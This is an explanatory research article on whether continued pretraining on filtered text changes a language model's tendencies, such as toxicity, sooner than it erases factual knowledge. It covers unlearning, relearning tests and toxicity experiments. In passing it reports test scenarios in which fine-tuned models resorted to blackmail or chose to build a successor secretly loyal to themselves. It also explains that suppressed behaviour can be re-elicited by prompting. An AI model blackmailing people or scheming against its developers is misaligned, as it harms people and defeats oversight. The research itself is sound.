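# Does continued pretraining on filtered text change a model's dispositions more readily than it removes factual knowledge?

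## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

Continued pretraining means training an already trained language model further on ordinary documents. Developers use it to teach a model a new language or field. Researchers also use it to study how a model changes when its training text leaves something out, such as insults or papers on dangerous viruses. Many of them expect such training to change how a model tends to behave sooner than it removes what the model knows. That expectation sounds plausible, but it depends on comparing changes in behavior with losses of knowledge, which is easy to do incorrectly.

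### From raw text to assistant

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Pretraining is the first and by far the longest round of training. The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI are a good example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of training in *Olmo 3*. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, including web pages, academic papers and code.

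The team then midtrained the model on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. "Midtraining" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining, longer than post-training, and still including some general text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

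A developer can save a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, at any point during training. A released checkpoint is one that outsiders can download. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, has released a 6.9-billion-parameter model with 101 checkpoints from pretraining and 11 from the next stage. The model has had no post-training, so it does not follow instructions and often repeats itself.

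Continued pretraining starts from such a checkpoint and continues next-token prediction, typically for billions of tokens, according to *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025). The premise, according to *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), is that the model keeps part of its old knowledge while it learns the new. Many practitioners further protect the old knowledge with replay, which means mixing some of the earlier training data into the new data. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes a recipe by Ibrahim and colleagues that combines a little replay with raising the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) again. With this recipe, models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters learned from new text with almost no loss of performance on the old. People who want to use continued pretraining to remove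 knowledge are therefore using a method that others have tuned to prevent forgetting.

In a filter-only continuation, the researcher removes one kind of document from ordinary text, adds nothing, and trains the model on what remains. An added-document continuation inserts new documents, often synthetic ones, that show a wanted or unwanted tendency. Reports of "training on better data" can mean either, though removing bad examples is a different treatment from supplying good ones. Both need a control continuation, in which the model gets the same further training on the same number of unfiltered tokens. Any extra training changes a model somewhat, and without the control, researchers can't tell how much of the change came from the filter or the added documents.

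### What the shortcut saves

The direct way to study filtering is to remove the documents before pretraining begins, so the model never trains on them. This is from-scratch filtering, and it takes a lot of compute. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI systems. They estimate that each run takes roughly 20,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

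At that rate, training on a further billion tokens takes 20,000 ÷ 550, or about 36 H100 hours. The Olmo 3 figures give the same answer. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model at 7,700 tokens per second on each chip, so one chip would need about 130,000 seconds, or 36 hours, to process a billion tokens. At the $2 per H100 hour that they assume, this costs about $73 instead of $40,000.

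An experiment needs more than one continuation, but ten filtered continuations with ten matching controls would take about 730 hours, under 4% of a single run from scratch. This makes it practical to repeat runs, which is rare in from-scratch work. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their runs with different random seeds, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

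A model from a filtered run has never been trained on the removed documents, whereas a continued model has been trained on all of them and goes without them only for the last billion tokens, less than 0.2% of its training. The saving from continued pretraining is worthwhile only if briefly excluding the documents at the end has similar effects to never including them. That may be truer of some properties than others, which is why the contrast between tendencies and facts matters in practice.

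### Tendencies, facts and procedures

A disposition is what a model tends to do by default across many contexts: its tone, its toxicity, the choices it makes in the role of an assistant. Evaluation researchers more often call this a "propensity". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally distinguishes what a system tends to do, its propensities, from what it can do, its capabilities. In one test question from Tice and colleagues, the model must imagine designing its own successor and choose whether to make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The question supplies both answers, so the model needs no special knowledge to pick either.

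Factual knowledge consists of specific statements that a model can recall. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the example that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. A model can use general good sense to infer that this happened in the mid-twentieth century, but not to tell whether the year was 1948 or 1949.

Procedural knowledge is knowing how to carry out a multi-step task. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) defines a procedure as a sequence of actions directed at a goal, and scores a model's instructions by checking for any failure that would prevent the goal from being achieved. In one example, the task is to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment. The model's list covered the notary, the letters and the receipts, but left out the 30 days during which the co-owners may buy the share themselves,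 which made the procedure useless even though most of the steps were right. Hazardous know-how is largely procedural, so a test of isolated facts can overestimate or underestimate how much of it a model has.

Dispositions and capabilities also differ in how they relate to success. Psychometricians often model the chance of success on a test item as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the subject's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply the chance changes around b, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this cannot work for propensities, because too much caution can spoil a decision just as too little can. They multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)), with θ now standing for the propensity, and rescale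 the product. The resulting curve is highest in an ideal band between b₁ and b₂ and falls off on either side.

Loss of knowledge and change in disposition are hard to compare because knowledge has a floor and dispositions don't. On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing gets about 25%. But a model that becomes less rude becomes more polite, and there is no score at which it has no disposition either way. The question of how much has been removed is therefore much clearer for facts than for tendencies.

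### Filtering for values and filtering for capabilities

Value filtering removes text, such as abuse in forum archives, to change what a model tends to do, while capability filtering removes text, such as virology papers, to limit what it can do. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, treat the two separately. They describe toxicity as a "fuzzy" characteristic that filtering is well known to reduce, whereas their own aim is to weaken one capability while preserving related ones. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology. They also note that most frontier laboratories already use some basic data filtering for safety.

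The EU's code of practice for AI makes a similar distinction. According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, the code requires providers to consider a model's capabilities as well as other sources of risk, including propensities such as a tendency to hallucinate.

This distinction is based on the filter's purpose, though, and a single document can contain both knowledge and values. For example, a filter that deletes a gloating forum post about breaking into a company's network removes both a method and an attitude. The label "value filter" therefore describes what the designer hoped to change, and the actual effect on the model has to be measured.

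### A claim with two verbs

The claim examined here is that continued pretraining on filtered text shifts a model's dispositions more readily than it removes factual knowledge. It has two parts, that the training changes dispositions and that it leaves factual knowledge in place.

Removing a fact is a stricter standard than shifting a disposition. A disposition has shifted if the model's default output changes, for example if it insults people in 2% of its replies instead of 6%. A fact has been removed only if no trace of it remains in the weights. Deeb and Roger define removal formally. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If a procedure removes the date, the weights it produces should not be predictably different in that case. They write this as I(U(θ), Y) = 0, meaning that the treated weights U(θ) and the true answer Y share no information.

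Suppression lies between the two, where an output becomes rare but the model keeps what it needs to produce it. In *SoK*, a survey of "unlearning" (techniques for making a trained model forget chosen data), Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) classify methods by whether they aim at removal or only at suppression. Their ideal of forgetting is a model retrained without the data, and they judge a treated model by how closely its outputs match the retrained model's. Researchers could hold dispositions to the same standard, but few who report a drop in toxicity do so.

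An everyday example shows the problem. A man who swears a lot takes a job in a very polite office. After a month, his colleagues hear him swear perhaps once a week. When they ask for his childhood phone number, he recites it at once. They conclude that habits change faster than memories.

But they judged the swearing by listening at lunch and the number by asking for it. If they had listened at lunch for both, they would have found that he hardly ever mentions the number either, and if they had asked for both, he could have produced every swear word he ever knew. The contrast looked so large because they switched methods, and it shrinks or vanishes when either method is used for both. The claim about language models could still be true, since a difference might remain after the measurements match, but a drop in toxicity alongside a surviving fact is not yet evidence of that difference.

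### Three ways of looking

Experimenters have three main ways to find out what a model retains. Each works for dispositions and for facts.

| Measurement | For a disposition such as rudeness | For a fact such as a founding year |
|---|---|---|
| Default output | Give ordinary prompts and count the rude replies | Ask the plain question and count the correct answers |
| Elicitation by prompting | Show the model some rude exchanges first, or ask it to play a bully | Reword the question, change its format, or try a jailbreak (a prompt built to get round refusals) |
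| Relearning test | Train briefly on rude text and time the return of rudeness | Train briefly on the lost material and time the return of correct answers |

Default output is the right measure of what ordinary users will encounter, but it cannot distinguish suppression from removal. Elicitation can help distinguish them, though a failed attempt is weak evidence of removal because another prompt might succeed. The prompt must also not supply the fact or disposition being tested. This is a minor problem for facts but a serious one for dispositions, because a model that can imitate at all will turn rude after enough rude examples.

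The relearning test examines a model's weights by retraining it briefly. If the model recovers something much faster than a model that had never learned it could learn it, the first model had kept most of it. Deeb and Roger point out that the number of training steps can't be interpreted on its own, because nobody knows how many steps a model with no trace of the fact would have needed. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) provides that comparison by applying the same retraining to a "gold standard" model whose training data never contained the material.

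Deeb and Roger chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, applied unlearning methods to all of them, then retrained the model on 628 and tested it on 157 others. Retraining could not have taught the model those 157 facts, so any accuracy it regained on them came from knowledge that unlearning had failed to remove. For facts learned in pretraining, accuracy returned to at least 88% of its original level, even though two of the three methods had sharply cut accuracy before retraining. Those methods train directly against the facts, whereas continued pretraining on filtered text only omits them, so it would be surprising if it removed them more thoroughly.

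That method is harder to use for dispositions, because a model's rude replies are hardly independent of one another. The comparison has to be with a model that never had the tendency or never read the text behind it. Training such a model takes 20,000 H100 hours, which would cancel the saving in compute, but some already exist. EleutherAI released its unfiltered model together with sister models that differ only in the biology text filtered out of their training data, or in safeguards added afterwards. Tice and colleagues built their own unfiltered baseline on the same checkpoint and released a companion model filtered of most text about AI. A researcher with a few hundred GPU hours can therefore continue training one model on filtered text and test a disposition and a body of facts against models trained without the relevant documents from the start.

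## Why would clean text change a tendency sooner than a fact?

A step of next-token training changes what the model predicts in the contexts it has just read, and affects other contexts only to the extent that they use the same weights. Almost all clean text provides evidence about tone, but it provides almost no evidence about a fact it never mentions. This is a good reason to expect a tendency to change sooner than a fact. However, the argument depends on whether the new text provides evidence about something, which doesn't exactly match the distinction between tendencies and facts.

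### How a document changes predictions elsewhere

At every position in a document, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Differentiating the loss shows that training pushes that token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p and pushes every other logit down in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. So if the model gave an insult a high probability and a polite word came next, training lowers the insult's logit, even though nobody has labeled the insult as bad.

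Ren and Sutherland (2024) worked out how a step on one context, x, changes the prediction in another context, x′. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their result as

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, and G is the gap between what the model predicted in x and what came next. K measures how much the two contexts depend on the same weights in the same way, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. If K is close to zero, training on x has almost no effect on the model's predictions in x′. The formula is an approximation for one small step of plain gradient descent. Text is more complicated because each token depends on the tokens before it, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the same decomposition to that case.

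Training can therefore change a model's prediction for a context if the training text contains that context, or another whose prediction depends on the same weights.

A hostile writer could sneer in almost any sentence, so almost any polite sentence is mild evidence that the writer isn't hostile. If the model has an internal quantity that represents hostility and affects its predictions in many contexts, each clean document lowers that quantity, making hostile text less likely in all those contexts.

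The founding year of the World Health Organization helps predict the next word only after a few kinds of phrase about the organization. Text that never mentions it therefore gives no direct signal about whether the year was 1948 or 1949. Training on such text still changes the weights that store the date, because other predictions use them too, but nothing in the text pushes them in a particular direction.

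Whether the model keeps training on a fact also depends on the filter. A toxicity filter keeps an encyclopedia article on the World Health Organization, so the model continues to train on the dates in it. A virology filter removes articles about virology, so the model stops training on the facts in them. A researcher who trains a model on non-toxic text and reports that toxicity fell while general knowledge survived has compared something the filter removed with something it kept.

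Some evidence suggests that tone works through shared weights. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned models to adopt an unsafe persona in one domain and measured how often the persona appeared there and in other domains. When the training could update every layer, the two rates often followed a straight line once the researchers converted them to positions on a bell curve. The line was steeper in all ten pairs of domains when they updated only early layers. But these experiments taught the models a tendency, so they do not show that leaving a tendency out of the text lowers it everywhere in the same orderly way.

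### A worked example

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose one logit, z, shared by every context, sets the probability p = σ(z) that the model enters a toxic mode. At the start, p is 10%, so z is about −2.2. Clean text never shows the mode, so the loss at each step is −log(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to z is p. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent lowers z by 0.01 on the first step. Once p has fallen to 1%, each step lowers z by only 0.001.

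Treating the steps as continuous, the number needed to get from p₀ to p₁ is

steps ≈ (1/η) · [1/p₁ − 1/p₀ + ln(odds₀/odds₁)]

where the odds are p/(1 − p). To reach 1% takes 10 × (100 − 10 + 2.4), or about 920 steps. To reach 0.1% takes about 9,900. The toxic mode becomes half as common within the first 107 steps and then fades more and more slowly, because the gradient shrinks with the probability. A short run on clean text would look impressive and still leave a stubborn remainder.

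Suppose the model recalls a fact with 90% probability, the clean text never mentions it, and training on other matters moves its logit by 0.001 at each step, up or down at random. These steps mostly cancel, so after n of them the logit is typically 0.001 × √n from where it started. After 920 steps that distance is 0.03, which changes the probability of recall by about 0.3 percentage points. The fact's logit would typically need about 5.8 million random steps to move as far as the toxic one moves in 920.

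The size of the noise is an assumption, but a larger value wouldn't change the result much. If the random steps were ten times larger, as large as the first steps against toxicity, the fact's logit would drift by 0.3 in 920 steps, and recall would end up around 87% or 92%, depending on the direction of the drift. The toxic logit moves further, by 2.4 in the same number of steps, because its steps all point the same way.

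In this example, 9,900 steps on clean text lower the toxic mode's logit from −2.2 to −6.9 without erasing the mode, and raising the logit again restores it. On toxic text the gradient is 1 − p, which is close to its maximum when p is tiny, so about 48 steps would return p to 10%.

### What Adam changes

Most developers train language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so the weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, whether the gradient is large or small. The table shows what happens in the example if the toxic logit falls by a fixed 0.001 per step.

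| Toxic mode falls to | Steps, plain gradient descent | Fact's logit drifts by | Steps, fixed size as under Adam | Fact's logit drifts by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 107 | 0.01 | 750 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 920 | 0.03 | 2,400 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 9,900 | 0.10 | 4,700 | 0.07 |

The tendency's decline no longer slows as it becomes rarer. Going from 1% to 0.1% now takes about as long as going from 10% to 1%, and reversing the decline takes as long as the decline did. Recall of the fact still barely changes, because its training steps point in random directions and their total effect grows only with the square root of their number, while the consistent steps that change the tendency add up in proportion to their number.

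The Adam optimizer causes a more serious problem for the claim that an unmentioned fact receives only noise. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters further on new text, usually Korean, without replay, and looked for the weights whose changes caused the forgetting. Much of it came from the output embeddings, the per-token vectors the model uses to compute its logits. In five of their settings, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting without harming learning.

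Their explanation is that the softmax rule gives any token that never appears in the new text a small downward push at every position. The push always has the same sign, and Adam divides it by its own size, which turns it into an almost full step. So training does push against an answer the filtered text never contains, such as the name of a virus. Editing the drifted vectors after training recovered less than 5% of what the models had lost, because the same vectors had also picked up changes that compensated for the drift, and editing disrupts those too.

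The size of this effect depends on how much vocabulary the new text lacks. When Han and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on new text, its loss on its old text rose by 0.04 nats (a unit of log-probability) after mathematics, 0.08 after code and 0.66 after Korean. When they fine-tuned on ordinary English instructions, which introduce no new vocabulary, freezing the output embeddings prevented only 2.7% of the forgetting in that model and 0.3% in a larger one. A filter-only continuation keeps nearly all everyday vocabulary, so the effect should be small overall. It should be largest for specialist terms found mainly in the removed documents, which are the ones a capability filter targets. However, Han and colleagues measured loss on whole bodies of text, not recall of single facts.

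### Tendencies that clean text never meets

Some tendencies appear only in certain contexts, and the mechanism predicts that filtering out those contexts can leave the tendency in place, just as it can leave a fact in place. For example, a model may be rude mainly when the text before it is already a quarrel. If the filter has removed the quarrels, the model is never trained on the situations in which it is rude. Unless it shares enough weights between quarrels and ordinary text, training should change the rudeness only randomly. This is a reason to measure toxicity separately after toxic and non-toxic prompts.

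The same reasoning can apply to facts. Suppose a filter deletes every sentence containing "1948" but leaves others about when the World Health Organization began. The training text still raises the question but never gives the old answer, so the model should quickly stop giving it, as it would with an insult.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a related experiment, although it used supervised fine-tuning on conversations rather than continued pretraining. In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, the team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 post-training data, using responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro in some runs and the original Olmo responses in others. With Gemini's responses, the model picked up two unwanted traits. It expressed doubt that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

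The team then identified the 734 prompts for which either set of responses mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses with Olmo's on those prompts alone removed the confusion about the year, while dropping the prompts had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 role-playing prompts, where replacing the responses removed the behavior but dropping the prompts did not.

One of the team's hypotheses is the mechanism just described, in which the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining because, without the prompts, the training data no longer settles how it should behave in such cases. The results only partly fit this hypothesis. Both traits went away when every response came from the Olmo data, so pretraining had not determined them. Google DeepMind suspects that related behavior in the remaining Gemini responses produced the traits, but could not tell whether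 it did so through milder examples of them or through a more general impression of what kind of assistant was speaking. The experiment is good evidence that dropping examples has a different effect from replacing them, but weaker evidence about why.

### Two timescales in a made-up language

The worked example assumes that a steady push changes outputs quickly while noise changes stored information slowly. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly that in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. Their procedure, which they call fine-tuning, is a small-scale version of continued pretraining on filtered text. They removed one kind of sequence from the data and trained the model on next-token prediction, without adding or replaying any data.

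Most of their experiments use an artificial language, the Random Hierarchy Model. Each sequence starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, other rules replace each of those with another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. The model trains only on these tokens. In the main experiment there are 24 symbols at each level, and each symbol has six alternative rules, which act as synonyms because they all express the same symbol. This gives about 11 trillion possible sequences, so a model can't memorize them and has to learn the rules.

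Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer of 12.6 million parameters on this language for a million steps. Then they deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. They tracked the deleted rules in three ways.

- The generation probe had the model write sequences of its own, worked out which rules it had used, and counted the deleted ones.
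- The representation probe took a sequence, replaced one rule with a deleted synonym, and compared the model's internal state before and after. If the model still understands the deleted rule, the two states are nearly identical, since the meaning is the same.
- A prediction test put deleted rules in the context and asked for a continuation that used only permitted rules, which the model can get right only if it can still read the deleted ones.

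The deleted rules' share of the model's own writing soon fell from one half to nearly zero at every level, starting with the rules that produce the tokens and ending with those at the top of the tree. The internal states did not change then, and the model still predicted well from contexts full of deleted rules. The representations broke down only after orders of magnitude more steps, and the model began to fail the prediction test at about the same time.

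Suppression was also far easier than learning. In pretraining, each further level of the hierarchy took about six times as much data to learn. The time to suppress a level grew only as the square root of the number of rules kept, or about 1.7 times per level. The team suggests this is because the model can reuse the hierarchy it has already built and only has to change which option it picks. They justify this mathematically for the lowest level and describe the higher levels as an open problem.

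#### Testing whether noise is the cause

Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning for Adam that underlies the table above. If each update is about η in size, where η is the learning rate, then t updates in a consistent direction move a weight by ηt, while t random ones move it by about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a weight a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for consistent updates and 1/η² for random ones. Tripling the learning rate should make outputs change in a third as many steps and representations decay in a ninth as many.

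The experiment used three learning rates η spanning a factor of ten. Rescaling time by η made the suppression curves coincide, while the representation curves coincided when time was rescaled by η². Late in training, the total distance the weights had moved also grew as the square root of the number of steps, as in a random walk.

A second test, called bounded suppression, stopped the steady push against the deleted rules once they were already unlikely. The loss ignored any token whose logit was more than 8 nats below the highest one, which made it about 3,000 times less likely than the top token. As expected, the rate at which the model used the rules stopped falling, but their representations decayed on the same curve as before. So the model lost the rules because its weights kept drifting, not because training kept pushing the rules down.

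The effects of two other changes to training fit that account. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero, did not change how quickly the suppression happened, but when strong enough it made the representations decay earlier. It acts over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay, so with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a typical λ of 0.1, it acts over about 100,000 steps. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values delayed that decay. When this pull was strong, the model still understood the deleted rules throughout the run but almost never used them.

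The team also retrained the models on the full language. When retraining began between the two timescales, the models recovered the suppressed rules above the lowest level much faster than a new model could learn them. Once the representations had gone, that advantage remained only for the top-level rules. This check used a single random seed.

#### The result in ordinary language

Luo and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside a toy grammar by pretraining a 34-million-parameter model on 3.3 billion tokens of documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then training it on English alone. The model had almost stopped writing French well before step 100. Its internal handling of French held up until about step 100 and then deteriorated. They measured this by whether the model still distinguished a coherent sentence from one with its words shuffled. A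 model retrained before step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. From step 1,000 onwards, relearning took nearly as long as for a model that had never seen French. The result was similar for English and Turkish, which share much less structure.

Even the slow process was fairly quick here. One hundred training steps used 3.3 million tokens, about 0.1% of the model's pretraining data. The billion-token continuation described earlier was a larger share of its model's 550 billion pretraining tokens. These figures don't transfer directly to larger models, which forget much less from the same amount of new text. In Han and colleagues' experiments, 40 million tokens of Korean raised the loss on the old data by 0.66 nats in a 410-million-parameter model and by 0.10 in a 12-billion-parameter model, although the larger model's loss was still rising when they trained it for longer. Dropping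 French entirely may also have sped up the decline, because training keeps lowering the probability of tokens that no longer appear. This didn't affect the artificial language, whose restricted sequences still used the same symbols.

The evidence from larger models is thin. Luo and colleagues trained the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder models on Python files after converting all indentation to four spaces or all string formatting to one style. They report similar separations only "in limited cases". They rewrote most of the files and dropped only the 7% that did not parse or still contained the old style after conversion, so the models often saw the preferred style where the old one would have been.

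#### What the experiment leaves open

These results are the best support for the mechanism, but they compare the output and the internal representation of the same rules, not values with facts. Luo and colleagues measured how quickly each changes and found that the output changes sooner. A fact would also have two timescales, one for how often the model states it and one for how long the model retains it. The results don't show whether a disposition goes through either stage sooner than a fact does.

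The artificial language also can't test the prediction that a tendency survives in contexts the new text lacks. The team gave their restricted model the first halves of sequences in which half the rules were deleted ones, and it completed them almost entirely with permitted rules. This doesn't count against the prediction, because the model still represented the deleted rules in the same way as their permitted synonyms, so a context containing them was not new to it.

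The language was built so that a deleted rule in the first half did not predict whether another would follow. The bilingual documents had no such clustering either, because the language of each sentence was chosen at random. In human text, however, one insult makes the next more likely, and a model learns to pick up the tone of what it has just read.

### The learning rate in real language models

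If Luo and colleagues are right about the learning rate, a researcher can use it to adjust how much knowledge continued pretraining destroys for a given change in behavior. Suppose the behavioral change requires the learning rate η times the number of steps t to reach some value C. The random drift by then is η√t, which equals √(ηC). Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore requires ten times as many steps but reduces the drift by a factor of about three. A long run at a low learning rate should then show a larger contrast between tendencies and facts than a short run at a high learning rate that changes behavior equally.

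More general work on forgetting supports this. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small English models on Spanish until all of them reached the same Spanish loss. Lower learning rates took more steps and did less damage to the models' English, but only down to a certain rate. Below that, lowering the rate further took proportionally more steps without reducing the damage. Noise can't explain the remaining forgetting, because the noise should have kept shrinking as the rate fell. More likely, learning Spanish itself interfered with English.

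Marek and colleagues traced part of that interference to a lack of spare capacity. A 6-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not learn Spanish without overwriting English, whereas one trained on 20 tokens per parameter could. Tice and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, or about 80 per parameter, so those models should have spare capacity. A small model trained for a very long time may not, and in such a model even harmless new text could displace facts.

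A model's factual answers do change when the learning rate is high. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) continued training models to update their knowledge and counted how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Across 191 combinations of model, learning rate and other settings, gains and losses rose together, with a correlation of 0.68. For every ten points of new correct answers gained, the models lost about six points of old ones, plus a small constant loss. In two of the smaller models, losses exceeded gains at the highest learning rates. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact, but a claim that knowledge survived should specify the learning rate.

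### The model as a mixture of writers

A second argument for the same contrast uses probability instead of gradients. *The persona selection model*, an essay by researchers at Anthropic, describes pretraining as learning to imitate a huge range of characters, or personas, drawn from the people, fictional figures and AI systems in the text. The model learns a probability distribution over these characters. Post-training then acts as evidence about which character the AI assistant is. It raises the probability of characters who would have given the trained response and lowers the probability of the others.

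The model's probability for a text is a weighted sum, P(text) = Σ wₖPₖ(text), where wₖ is the weight of persona k and Pₖ(text) is the probability that this persona writes the text. Reading a text multiplies each weight by Pₖ(text) and rescales the weights to add up to one. A rude writer is less likely than a courteous one to produce a clean document, so clean documents reduce the weight of rude writers. But a text on gardening is equally likely under the hypotheses that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 and from 1949, so reading it doesn't change their relative weights.

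This supports the direction of the predicted change but is no guide to its speed. If a rude writer were half as likely as a polite one to write each clean document, an ideal reader would need only four documents to bring the odds of rudeness from one in ten to below one in a hundred. No language model changes that fast. The essay discusses the strict reading, on which fine-tuning is exactly this kind of updating, but describes it as somewhat too strong for the evidence. A separate summary, Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, expresses confidence that the model it describes captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less confidence that it is complete or will stay accurate as post-training grows.

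The theory is also about post-training on conversations, so applying it to filtered documents extends it beyond that setting. The closest evidence in the essay is an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they then told the model to be Pangolin, it answered in German without having seen an example of this. So plain documents can shift a persona. But this experiment added documents, and the essay's other examples of training also add new material. None of them shows that a persona fades when training no longer includes text about it.

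The essay is more helpful on whether the old personas are still there after training on clean text. It cites Wang and colleagues, who found an internal feature in GPT-4o that largely controls whether the model behaves badly after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The same feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary pretraining text, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened something the model already had. If clean text works in reverse, it weakens the feature without removing it, and a prompt that contains enough evidence of an unpleasant speaker can activate it again.

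A commenter on *The persona selection model* objected that its theory explains too much. The essay counts it as a success that models trained to write insecure code often become malicious in general. But most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, the commenter argued, so the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. The commenter wanted predictions made in advance. One of the essay's authors replied that the code looked deliberately sabotaged, and pointed to a clearer case, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names began answering as if it lived in the 19th century. The commenter conceded that this result was harder to dismiss.

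The bird experiment also undermines a clear division between tendencies and facts. The model's answers now included the claim that the United States has 38 states. It had not been trained on the number of states, and training on old bird names probably did not delete the right answer. The change of persona changed a factual answer along with the style, so a fact can disappear from a model's default output as quickly as its tone can change.

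## How far does toxicity fall when training continues on non-toxic text?

Toxicity was the first disposition that researchers tried to change by continuing a model's training on filtered text, starting in 2020. A short run on clean text makes toxic output noticeably rarer, but much of it returns when the prompt is toxic. This basic result has held up, though the size of the drop depends on the model and on how toxicity is measured. Several of the experiments also tested the model's other abilities, so their results cover both a disposition and some knowledge in the same run.

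### How researchers score toxicity

Most of this work uses a test that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues introduced in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). They took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic and 77,000 are not. The model continues each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time.

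A classifier called Perspective then gives each continuation a score from 0 to 1. The score estimates the probability that a reader would find the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. A score of 0.9 therefore means a higher estimated probability than 0.6, not a worse insult.

Researchers report two numbers. For expected maximum toxicity, they take the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt and average these over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Both describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they are much higher than the rate for a single attempt. If each continuation is toxic with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is

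P = 1 − (1 − q)²⁵

Without a prompt, GPT-2 has a toxicity probability (P) of 33%, which corresponds to a q of only 1.6%. Because P flattens out near 100%, a large improvement on very provocative prompts can look small. For example, halving q from 20% to 10% lowers P only from 99.6% to 93%.

### GPT-2 and the cleanest web pages

Gehman and colleagues ranked the documents in OpenWebText by their Perspective scores and kept the least toxic 2%, or about 150,000 documents. They then trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on these for three passes. This is what happened to the two measures:

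| Prompt | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% → 9% | 0.44 → 0.30 |
| Non-toxic | 48% → 23% | 0.51 → 0.37 |
| Toxic | 88% → 59% | 0.75 → 0.57 |

The team did not run a strict control, which would have continued training on unfiltered text without labels, but one of their other runs comes close. They trained GPT-2 on a random sample of documents, each labeled as toxic or non-toxic, and then put the non-toxic label in front of every prompt. Even with that label, toxicity probability fell only to 84% after toxic prompts and 44% after non-toxic ones. Most of the drop in the main experiment therefore came from the filter rather than the extra training.

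They also trained a copy of the model on the most toxic 2% of documents, which makes it possible to separate the filter's effect on toxicity from its effect on general quality. The usual measure of quality here is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better. On held-out web text, perplexity rose from 18.04 to 18.57 after training on the clean documents and to 18.53 after training on the toxic ones. Both increases were small and almost equal, so they probably came from training on a narrow selection of text, whether clean or toxic.

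Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, trained GPT-2 on different amounts of non-toxic text and tested it on 1,225 especially provocative prompts. The original model produced toxic text 38.9% of the time. Training on the least toxic 2% of their documents lowered this to 16.5%, and training on the least toxic 5% lowered it to 11.2%. The larger set was slightly more toxic but contained two and a half times as much text, so three passes over it meant about two and a half times as many training steps. The additional training seems to have mattered more than the small difference in toxicity.

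Training on the larger set reduced insults from 31.9% to 7.9%, but flirtatious text only from 27.6% to 15.8%. The filter ranked documents by overall toxicity, so it was less likely to remove flirtatious ones.

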